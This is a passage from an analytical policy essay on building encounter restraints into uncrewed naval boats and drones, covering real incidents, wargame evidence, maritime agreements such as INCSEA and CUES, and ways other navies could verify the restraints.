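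A seven-second turn leaves no time to ask an officer, so officers have to approve this exception when they approve the ranking. The boat can still sound one short blast on its horn, the standard signal for a turn to the right, and the operator can radio the frigate afterwards to explain. The navy should also investigate every use of the exception, because frequent use means the planner is too easily letting the boat get into situations with few safe options. Locking the gun at a steep angle would have avoided the conflict.

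Self-defence should stay outside the ranking and be left to an officer, who can switch the gun rule off. If "protect the boat from attack" were ranked above the gun rule, the software would have to judge the other crew's intentions, which would amount to automatic release.

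## How a platform that keeps every rule can still look threatening

Suppose the patrol boat works as its engineers intended. Its gun points upwards, its radar stays in search mode, and it slows down as it nears a frigate. The frigate's crew may still suspect that the hull is full of explosives. The restraints control what the boat does, but the crew's interpretation also depends on what other small boats have done lately.

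Crews have good reasons to worry. TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* traces the danger to 2017, when a Houthi drone boat full of explosives hit a Saudi frigate. Ukraine's drone boats later helped drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from its bases in Crimea. On 12 July 2026, the United States used explosive boats in combat for the first time, against Iran. Prentis (2026) reports in *The American Shahed* that US Central Command openly called them "one-way attack sea drones".

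### A slow boat with a camera

The Lightfish is a 12-foot uncrewed boat made by Seasats, a Californian company. On 16 June 2026, local time, one met a Chinese Type 052D destroyer about 73 miles north-west of the Philippine island of Luzon. The destroyer was inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, according to the Reuters report *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (The Straits Times, 2026). Seasats' chief executive, Mike Flanigan, told TWZ that the boat tracked the ship by radar from about ten nautical miles and filmed it from as close as several hundred metres. The destroyer changed course, which TWZ calls evasive action, but Flanigan said the company didn't know why the ship turned, and it seems to be barely moving in the video.

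Most encounter restraints would have made no difference. The boat carried a camera and no weapon, and was too slow to simulate an attack. An earlier Lightfish voyage covered about 7,500 nautical miles in six months, an average of less than 2 knots. The cap on closing speed described earlier, with a 500-metre stand-off and three minutes' warning, would not slow a 2-knot boat until it was about 690 metres from the ship. The stand-off distance might have kept the Lightfish slightly further away, but video from 600 metres would probably have annoyed Beijing just as much.

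In June 2025, on that earlier voyage, the Chinese destroyer *Nanchang* came within metres of a Lightfish north-west of Guam and shadowed it for 20 minutes. Breaking Defense's *USV maker Seasats says drone came within meters of Chinese warship* (2025) reports that the boat was broadcasting its position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to avoid collisions. Seasats learned of the encounter only afterwards. A stand-off rule would not have helped, because the destroyer approached the boat.

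China did not fire on either boat, but it complained about the second encounter. On 30 July 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "dangerous approaches" to Chinese naval vessels, according to Xinhua's *China warns against dangerous approaches to naval vessels* (2026). Four weeks later a defence ministry spokesman said that anyone who crossed the line would bear the consequences, as 澎湃新闻's *美1艘无人艇近距离拍摄中国军舰，国防部回应* (2026) reports. Neither report gives a distance or a speed, so an engineer trying to respect that line would have to guess where it is.

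In the Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war privatised*, the researcher Cory Alpert imagines a Chinese captain mistaking such a boat for a bomb sent by Manila or Washington. He argues that a hull "barrelling toward a warship will look the same regardless of its payload". That is true of a fast boat, but the Lightfish is slow, and TWZ thinks the destroyer's crew may have recognised that it posed little danger. Flanigan says his boats meet merchant ships almost daily without trouble. But if a Lightfish repeated the June encounter today, the crew would probably have heard about the American attacks in July, and the same behaviour could alarm them more, even if the boat's software were unchanged.

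### Two drones that drew fire

In late February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* mistakenly fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea. Both missed. The frigate had only just arrived to protect merchant ships from Houthi attacks. Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, reports that the Germans first asked nearby allies about the drone. The drone's friend-or-foe transponder, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, was off. A German official quoted by Bruxelles2 (2024) added that the drone was moving fast and that 15 merchant ships were in the area.

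Nobody has alleged that the MQ-9 aimed at anything or simulated an attack. The frigate used long-range missiles, so the drone was probably well outside any stand-off distance a designer would choose. A working transponder or a correct answer from the allied command would probably have prevented the shots, but a list of forbidden acts doesn't cover these omissions.

Engineers could encode this as a duty to keep the transponder on near friendly ships unless an officer turns it off. The officer may have good reason to turn it off, because any transmission can help an enemy find the drone. In this case the rule would also have applied to people, since US forces were controlling the MQ-9 from Bahrain, according to marineforum.

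On 3 February 2026 an F-35C fighter from the carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* shot down an Iranian drone in the Arabian Sea, about 500 miles from Iran. Central Command said the drone had "aggressively approached" the ship "with unclear intent" and had kept coming despite "de-escalatory measures", which it did not describe. Iran's Tasnim news agency, as relayed by TWZ's *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone (Updated)*, said the drone was on a lawful reconnaissance flight and had sent back its pictures before losing contact.

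The Maritime Executive's *Fighter From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone* (2026) describes a public flight track on which an Iranian drone cruised at 12,000 feet, then sped up and dropped sharply to 3,000 feet. Nobody has confirmed that this was the drone the fighter shot down. If it was, a motion limit on descending near foreign warships would have removed one of the most alarming parts of the flight.

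The limits would also have had to apply far enough from the carrier. With a one-mile stand-off and three minutes' warning, a 100-knot drone is allowed to fly straight at a ship until it is six miles away, and a carrier's commander might well order a fighter to shoot it before it gets that close. Turning away when challenged would have been a better safeguard. Neither safeguard would have helped if an Iranian officer ordered the approach.

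### What wargames have shown

Some experts think that uncrewed platforms calm crises, because a government that loses a machine has no dead crew to avenge. The best-known experimental support comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he put groups of national security professionals through a crisis in which the other side shot down one of their aircraft, which was crewed in some games and a drone in others. Groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint. His survey experiment and historical case studies supported the result.

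For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame set in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their forces had to show resolve, a signal that a frigate's crew would probably miss at sea.

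Both results can be right because they concern different moments. Lin-Greenberg measured what leaders do after they learn they have lost a drone. The RAND game also covered the earlier stage, when machines act before anyone has understood the situation. But the game is weaker evidence because it did not compare otherwise identical crises with and without autonomy, and its results depended partly on how the designers expected the machines to behave.

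Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) includes a tabletop exercise that tested possible new rules for uncrewed systems in a hypothetical crisis. He concluded that one or both sides might set such rules aside in a serious US–China crisis, because drones offer a lower-stakes way to apply pressure, a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Governments might therefore lift encoded restraints just when crews are most nervous.

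Games like these are good at showing how officers and officials reason once they have the facts. Lin-Greenberg could also change one fact and keep the rest of the crisis the same, which is impossible with historical cases. But his players knew whether the lost aircraft had a crew. The *Hessen*'s crew had a radar contact they could not identify, and knew that a wrong guess might kill them or sailors on the merchant ships nearby. Players at a table are also not tired or frightened, and they have more than a minute to think.

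A navy could get better evidence by using a ship's bridge simulator to measure the reaction that the restraints are supposed to prevent. Many crews would see a small boat make the same approach, but only half would see people on its deck. Researchers would record when each crew sounds the alarm, trains its guns or asks permission to fire. They could then repeat the approach with the boat's gun stowed, with a radio call, or at half the speed.

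### Fewer deaths, more encounters

The events after the *Abraham Lincoln* incident fit the calming view. On the day the fighter shot down the drone, the White House said that talks with Iran later that week were still scheduled. Cancellation would have been much more likely if the Iranian aircraft had carried two pilots. But this is one case, and both governments already had reasons to talk. By July the two countries were attacking each other, although the loss of one drone is unlikely to have been the deciding factor.

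The opposite view is that commanders take more risks when no crew can die. TWZ and Shugart accept both this and the calming effect. TWZ notes that a state can use drones more provocatively and that its opponent can shoot them down more readily. Shugart expects more contests between rivals, perhaps including "bloodless violence", even if each contest is easier to end.

Whether the world becomes safer therefore depends on how many encounters occur and how likely each one is to cause a serious crisis. Suppose that crewed units from two navies have ten tense encounters a year, and that one in 100 leads to a serious crisis, which means one crisis every ten years. If uncrewed boats cut the risk to one in 500 but raise the number of encounters to 100 a year, there will be one crisis every five years. In this invented example, each encounter is five times less likely to cause a crisis, but crises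 happen twice as often. Nobody has measured the number of encounters or the risk per encounter for real fleets.

The calming effect also depends on nobody being killed on either side. A missile that misses a drone can hit something else, and a crew may wrongly assume that an approaching boat is just another one carrying a camera. Either error could kill people, and the dispute would then be about more than the loss of a $250,000 machine.

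Encoded restraints can make each encounter safer, but they don't stop a government from sending more boats. They might even encourage it, if admirals come to believe that a boat with its gun locked can safely go anywhere.

### Signals that no prohibition covers

The written restraints mostly concern single acts by single units, such as aiming a gun. A boat can follow them all and still alarm a crew by what it does over several days, by what it fails to do, or by what the boats around it are doing.

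Persistence is the simplest example. The Lightfish can stay at sea for up to six months, and its software does not tire. It could follow a frigate one mile off its quarter for three weeks without aiming anything at it or simulating an attack. But if it reported the frigate's position every minute, a missile battery ashore would have much of what it needed to attack, and the frigate's captain would know that. Engineers could cap the time a boat spends near any one warship, for instance at two hours a day within five miles. The navy would often want to lift this cap, since shadowing is ordinary naval work.

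The number of boats near a warship is harder to limit. The earlier rule, which lets one boat from a group go within three miles of a foreign warship, still allows eleven others to wait just outside, six minutes away at 30 knots. The rule also fails when boats belong to different navies and don't share data. A better version would have each boat count every small craft its own radar detects near the warship, whoever owns it, and stay well back if there are already three.

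A crewed ship that receives a radio challenge normally has someone aboard who can answer. If a boat stays silent, the other crew may assume that it has something to hide, when in fact the operator is busy with nine other boats. Silence is not an act, so a prohibition can't cover it, but temporal logic can express a duty to respond:

G( challenged → F[0, 60] (answered ∨ moving away) )

The symbol ∨ means "or", so within 60 seconds of any challenge, the boat must either have answered or be moving away. A filter can enforce the gun rule by blocking a command, but it can't produce a radio message that the planner never proposed. The monitor therefore needs a backup controller that can transmit a recorded reply, alert the operator and turn the boat. Moving away is more persuasive than the recorded reply, which may not convince anyone because an attacker could send the same recording.

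The last signal is particular to software. Forty boats running the same program may all turn in the same second, whereas crewed boats would react to the same news over several minutes and in slightly different ways. An observer who saw the simultaneous turn would naturally assume that somebody had given an order. The safety monitor itself could cause this if satellite navigation failed across a region, because every monitor might stop its boat and stow its gun at once. CNAS notes that rivals may deliberately provoke such reactions to learn how an uncrewed system is programmed. A random delay of up to a few minutes would break up the pattern for non-urgent actions, but it can't apply to avoiding a collision or turning a gun away from a ship.

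If another drone boat sank a tanker in the same strait on Tuesday, a boat's sensors also can't detect that. Its commander will know, and can raise the stand-off distance from 500 metres to three miles until crews in the area have calmed down.

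## Agreements between states and outside checks on encoded rules

A commander who widens a boat's stand-off distance to three miles makes the boat less alarming, but foreign captains cannot know about the change. If their governments had agreed on how uncrewed boats should behave, the captains would know what to expect and could complain when a boat did something else. Existing agreements might serve this purpose, provided they apply to uncrewed boats.

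### Whether the texts cover empty boats and aircraft

INCSEA seems to have the largest gap. Shugart writes that the Russian fighter's actions against the American MQ-9 in 2023 would have violated the agreement "if the aircraft had been crewed". On his reading, INCSEA's rules for aircraft cover only those with crews. The agreement would then neither protect uncrewed aircraft nor restrict them, so an uncrewed fighter could fly a mock bombing run at a destroyer without breaking it.

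The 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities is worded more broadly and covers "any military aircraft" of the two armed forces, and any warship or auxiliary ship (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). Its rule against hazardous interference with command networks could protect a drone's radio link, but the agreement has no rule against mock attacks or dumping fuel. "Military aircraft" may also imply a crew. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022), a guide to the law of naval war, defines a military aircraft as one with a crew under military discipline. For an "auxiliary aircraft", it requires only that the armed forces own or control the aircraft and use it for government service.

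CUES names uncrewed aircraft, so the only doubt is whether it covers uncrewed ships. Shugart concludes in a CNAS report that governments will need new or amended agreements to account for uncrewed surface ships. He has a good argument, because under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea a warship has an officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, so an empty patrol boat is probably not a warship. But CUES applies to "naval ships", which include naval auxiliaries, and *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* defines an auxiliary without mentioning a crew, as any vessel other than a warship that the armed forces own or exclusively control and use for non-commercial government service.

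The patrol boat fits the definition if it counts as a vessel, and US practice suggests it does. *Certifications and Exemptions under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea*, a US federal rule, lists four unmanned surface vehicles under the heading "Vessel". The U.S. Marine Corps handbook places unmanned systems beside auxiliaries in its chapter on naval craft. CUES therefore seems to cover uncrewed boats already. A government that wanted to avoid following the code could still argue that an armed boat is an odd sort of auxiliary, or that the restraints address commanding officers and masters, and the boat has neither. An explicit amendment would end both arguments, so Shugart's recommendation makes sense even if the gap in CUES is smaller than he suggests.

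| Text | Uncrewed aircraft | Uncrewed ships and boats |
|---|---|---|
| INCSEA | Not covered, on Shugart's reading | Unclear |
| 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities | Covered, unless "military aircraft" implies a crew | Covered if they count as auxiliaries |
| CUES | Covered by name | Probably covered, as auxiliaries |
| US–China memorandum | Little guidance, according to Shugart | Needs amending, according to Shugart |
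| ASEAN air guidelines | Covered by name | Outside their subject |

Coverage under CUES should also protect the uncrewed patrol boat. CUES advises against aiming at any "vessels or aircraft encountered", so the frigate's crew should not aim at the boat either. Other items protect it less well. The advice against lighting up a ship's bridge does not help a boat without one. CUES limits lasers only where they harm people or equipment, so it does not rule out dazzling the boat's camera for a minute without damaging it.

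Private boats such as the Lightfish fall outside CUES unless a navy takes exclusive control of them, and a foreign captain may not be able to tell when one has. The same problem already exists with merchant ships chartered by the U.S. Navy, which keep their owners' markings and show no sign of the charter.

Navies could fill most of these gaps without a new treaty. The symposium behind CUES accepts recommendations from any competent source, and its secretariat receives proposed amendments. Singapore has looked at a larger extension, taking the code under water, according to Parameswaran's *Where Is Singapore's New Underwater Naval Protocol?* Navies that adopt CUES are invited to tell the secretariat, and a navy could add in the same letter that it applies the restraints to its uncrewed boats, without waiting for its neighbours to do the same.

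INCSEA's annual reviews provide a route for changing the agreement. The two navies negotiated the 1973 protocol at the first review, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records that they were still holding these reviews in July 2018. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that in August 2017 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, named INCSEA as an agreement that could be refreshed. That offer predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it can't be relied on now.

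### Proposals for new rules

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on INCSEA. It would set rules of conduct for autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. States could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline. The agreement could be voluntary, but the states should write it down so that everyone knows what to expect. Ideally, breaking the rules would harm the state that broke them. The rule against aiming comes close to this in peacetime, since a frigate may sink a boat that aims at it.

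If no agreement is possible, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state declare its own rules, for example by warning that its autonomous ships will return fire. If every state did this and no machine fired first, there would be no shooting. But this scheme relies on weapons that fire automatically, and a false alarm could set them off, so a navy would do better to declare that its boats won't aim without an officer's order.

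The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to explore whether such an agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant in a project workshop believed people had spent more hours that day thinking about confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than in all the time before.

In a 2024 report, Shugart recommends that the United States begin with its own declaration while nine other countries that follow CUES, including Japan and the Philippines, announce matching measures. The United States would then seek "minimalist" changes through its existing maritime talks with China. A fuller agreement would follow, with radio frequencies for talking to uncrewed platforms, a promise not to blind their navigation sensors, including by dazzling cameras, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard them. Shugart also recommends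 a way for a state to signal that it has lost control of a platform.

Each of Shugart's steps lets a state opt out. In the fuller agreement, either side could declare its uncrewed systems exempt from everything except the nuclear ban. An open exemption is safer than a secret release of the restraints, even if the loophole looks large, because it warns foreign crews that an aimed gun may now be deliberate. Breaking Defense quotes Shugart as saying that negotiation will probably be "a tough slog", with China possibly of little help.

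In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) returns to the incidents agreement, now mainly as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. He stresses that it's hard to convince anyone that something software did was an accident. States that had agreed on the risk beforehand would have more reason to notify each other when an accident occurred. He expects this to work best in peacetime, and he thinks the precedent, INCSEA, reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

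These proposals concern how machines behave and what governments tell each other, but none would have states build encounter restraints into software. Horowitz and Scharre recommend international standards for testing military AI but accept that nobody could enforce or verify them. The closest to a proposal for encoded restraints is Horowitz's 2026 suggestion that the easiest measures might resemble permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. States could share such technology because it improves safety without improving capabilities, though he says it is unclear how this would work technically for AI.

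A monitor that keeps a gun pointed away from foreign ships seems a good candidate for sharing between states. If China copied an American design, Chinese boats would make fewer accidental threats and their guns would shoot no better. But no navy would share the sensors that feed the monitor.

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. A channel between capitals could help explain an incident at sea afterwards, but it would probably be too slow to stop one. If a boat's gun followed a destroyer for ten minutes, the incident would be over before the right officials could speak to each other. A direct line between the two fleets would be more useful, particularly if the officer at each end could order a boat to stow its gun. Shugart's report found that China had often rebuffed US efforts to restore military communications and seemed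 to regard such contact as a reward for better behaviour. A channel run on that basis might close during a crisis, when both navies would need it most.

For routine incidents, INCSEA offers a better model. The U.S. Navy tells its staff that their discussions with the Russian naval attaché are not diplomatic protests and should not be described that way. Officers can therefore ask what happened without starting a dispute between governments, and they could easily ask about faulty software in the same way.

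### What another navy can see

A foreign frigate's crew can film the patrol boat's gun, record the boat's radar and track its course. From these records they can tell whether the boat aimed its gun, held a tracking beam on the frigate or came too close. If the gun stayed upright, they can't tell whether a steel pin or a monitor held it there, or whether the planner had no use for it that day.

Shugart sorts possible commitments roughly by whether others can check them. They can often check a platform's weapons, position, speed, lights and broadcasts, but not whether it is under remote control or how it would respond to an attack. Horowitz and Scharre make the same distinction between behaviour, which others can watch, and code, which they can't.

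Even complete access to the code would give only brief reassurance, because the owner could load a different version by radio the day after foreign inspectors approved it.

Watching the boats has the same weakness as the owner's sea trials, and outsiders see far fewer hours. If foreign ships meet a navy's uncrewed boats 60 times and never see one aim, the boats could still be aiming in up to about 5 per cent of encounters, at the same 95 per cent confidence. For a fleet with 1,000 encounters a year, that could mean aiming nearly once a week. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters with no aiming seen, and the navy would probably have changed the software several times by then.

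### Checks that could help

| Check | What the other navy learns | How the owner could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge conduct alone | Whether a boat broke the rule in an encounter | It could behave well until the day it matters |
| Declare the limits | What to expect from the boat | It could declare limits that it has not built |
| Run shared test scenarios | How one version behaves in known situations | It could load special software for the test |
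| Open a sealed log after an incident | What the boat recorded about its gun, radar and release switch | It could falsify entries as the boat makes them, or refuse to open the log |
| Show the physical interlock | That the lock exists and works | It could remove the lock after the visit |

Judging conduct costs the least, requires no one to reveal secrets, and works from the first day. It also has established rules of evidence. The U.S. Navy wants a report of an INCSEA incident within 15 working days, with a chronology, a plot of everyone's positions, and video if possible. Video is most convincing when it shows part of the reporting ship in the foreground, and close-ups taken for intelligence are of limited value. Because an uncrewed boat's steerable camera takes such close-ups, the boat should also carry a fixed wide-angle camera that keeps part of its own deck in the picture. Its owners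 could then use the video to rebut false complaints and support their own.

A declaration makes conduct easier to judge only if it describes something visible. "Our boats carry their guns at 60° in peacetime" works well because any lookout with binoculars can see a breach. "Our guns stay 20° away from foreign ships" is harder to check from a moving deck. Outsiders cannot check "Only an officer can release the gun" at all, though it may be the most important of the three promises.

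Horowitz and Scharre also consider marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. They warn that levels of autonomy are hard to define and that observers may misunderstand them. A sign that the gun is locked would be more useful to a frigate's captain. A brightly painted steel brace holding the barrel upright would show this from a mile away. A green lamp would be cheaper, but it could stay lit after someone unlocked the gun.

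Two navies running shared tests would agree on a list of encounters, such as a warship passing at one mile, a challenge by radio and a crossing in heavy traffic. Each would run its own boat through them while the other watched from a ship. Simulations would be easier to arrange but also easier to rig. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them than on the road, and a boat's software could similarly detect a test and change how the boat behaves. The observing navy should therefore choose the courses, speeds and order of events on the day. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that testing also has a drawback, because better-tested systems are more reliable in a war.

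### Opening a sealed log

A log could help establish whether somebody ordered the act, which the boat's conduct alone does not show. Ten times a second, the boat's recorder would store the gun's direction, the radar's mode, whether the restraints were in force and who had last changed them. At 100 bytes an entry, this comes to about 600 kilobytes every ten minutes.

The recorder seals each ten-minute block by computing its fingerprint, a 32-byte number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the block. The boat sends the fingerprint to the other navy or to a neutral party and keeps the block itself. The recorder should add a random number to each block so that nobody can guess a routine entry and check the guess against the fingerprint. A day's fingerprints take up less than five kilobytes, which even a poor satellite link can carry. After an incident, the owner hands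 over one block, and the other navy computes its fingerprint again. If the result matches the fingerprint sent earlier, nobody has edited the block since the boat sealed it.

The match doesn't prove that the recorder's original entries were true. The other navy can test some of them by comparing the logged gun angles and radar times with its own video and recordings. If the log agrees with this evidence throughout, its record of the release switch, which nobody outside could see, is more believable. An owner determined to lie could still falsify that single entry, so the log is much more useful for supporting an honest navy's account than for exposing a dishonest navy.

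The owner can also refuse to share the log, as South Korea refused to compare its radar data with Japan's recordings after the 2018 incident. Navies should therefore agree beforehand on what they will release and how soon. Gun angles should be easy to agree on, because the U.S. Navy already holds that the details of an incident with Russian forces don't merit classification unless operational aspects require it. Radar modes are more sensitive, and a navy might agree to disclose only whether the radar had used a mode outside its permitted list.

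### Letting others inspect the lock

A physical interlock is the easiest restraint to show to a foreign inspector, who can look at a steel pin, pull on the barrel and watch a technician turn the key that cuts the laser's power, without seeing any code. With a numbered seal on the lock, the inspector could tell at the next visit whether anyone had opened it, but the crew of a frigate that met the boat between visits could not.

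Inspectors need the owner's invitation, because CUES affirms that naval ships are immune from the jurisdiction of other states. China may be slow to invite anyone or to accept an invitation. According to Shugart's report, Chinese experts tend to think verification favours the stronger side. They expect trust to come before inspection, whereas Western governments hope inspection will create it. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. A navy could accommodate this preference by showing its locks to every delegation at a regional gathering, so that no single rival has to ask.

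The best combination for the patrol boat is probably a visible, declared limit, with compliance judged by the boat's conduct and a sealed log kept for settling disputes. Inspection is worth adding for lasers and for one-way attack drones in their launch tubes, where a simple lock is enough. Inspection adds less for a gun that software must be able to release, because the inspector would be approving a lock that opens by radio.

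### Why states might refuse

Some governments want their ships and aircraft to make threats. Soviet warships deliberately "shouldered" American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade after the two countries signed INCSEA. Shugart's report lists close approaches by Chinese warships despite the memorandum with Washington, and concludes that such agreements do not effectively constrain deliberate escalation. A state that uses radar locks to warn foreign aircraft away is unlikely to ban its drones from doing the same.

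Horowitz and Scharre cite submarine warfare as a warning. Submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the rules broke down in the First World War. A restraint that makes an uncrewed platform useless will break down too. One that keeps a gun stowed during a peacetime patrol is more likely to last, because the navy loses little by following it.

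The objection is right about deliberate threats, but an encoded restraint doesn't require a state to give them up, because an officer can still release the gun. The restraint prevents only the threats that the state never meant to make, which weaken the deliberate ones. Even a government that relies on intimidation therefore has some interest in stopping its software from making threats by mistake.

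A second worry is that declaring a limit reveals to a rival what the platform won't do. If the patrol boat always turns away at 500 metres, a foreign ship can force it out of an area by steaming at it. If its gun takes 20 seconds to release, a boarding party knows how long it has. Horowitz raises the related concern that sharing information may reveal capabilities or help an adversary make its own systems more effective.

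Navies can avoid much of this by declaring the visible behaviour and keeping the rest secret. The frigate's captain needs to know that the gun will stay upright in an ordinary encounter, but not the exact angle in the software, how long a release takes or when an officer would approve one. The declaration should also say that the navy reserves its right to defend the boat. Herding is harder to prevent, but a rival would discover how to do it after a few encounters even if nobody had published the distance.

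These objections matter less to a navy that acts alone. If Japan's boats can't aim without an order, Japan has fewer accidents of its own even if no other country follows. Horowitz and Scharre compare a unilateral declaration to announcing which side of the road one will drive on, which works when both drivers want to avoid a crash. An encoded restraint requires less cooperation, because the boat won't start a crisis by pointing its gun at somebody even if the other side ignores the declaration.

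### Who gets the blame

When a restraint prevents most accidental aiming, any gun that is still aimed at a foreign ship is more likely to have been aimed on orders. Suppose that, over several years, a navy's uncrewed boats aim at foreign ships 100 times, 20 times on orders and 80 times by accident because of the software. A captain who sees a gun turn towards the ship should think an accident more likely than a threat. If a restraint then prevents 76 of the 80 accidents, 24 incidents remain, of which 20 are deliberate, so the chance that somebody gave an order rises from 20 per cent to about 83 per cent.

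This depends on whether the captain's government believes the restraint exists. If it thinks the chance is only even, the figure is about 32 per cent, because aimed guns are much more common without a restraint. The checks therefore determine how much anyone can infer from an incident, as well as deterring cheating.

The drawback of this inference is that the other navy will now probably assume that each of the four accidents remaining in the example was ordered. A navy that has said publicly that its boats cannot aim by themselves will find it harder to explain one that did. It needs to be able to open the log within hours and show that nobody released the gun and that the monitor failed. It would also help if the boat could signal the fault at the time. In 1974 the US and Soviet navies adopted a private table of signals for their ships to use with each other, and navies could add a signal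 to such a table meaning "disregard the movement of my weapons". A crew that received it might still prepare to fire, but would have a reason to wait a little longer.

Some governments may prefer to keep the blame uncertain. After the 2023 collision over the Black Sea, the United States accused two Russian fighters of unsafe conduct, while Russia said the drone had been flying towards the Russian border with its transponders off (The National, 2023). If the fighters had been uncrewed, Russia could also have blamed a software fault, and the United States would have struggled to disprove it. That excuse is harder to use for a state that has declared and demonstrated a restraint. This may deter some governments from making such a declaration, but it also gives other governments a reason to take one seriously.
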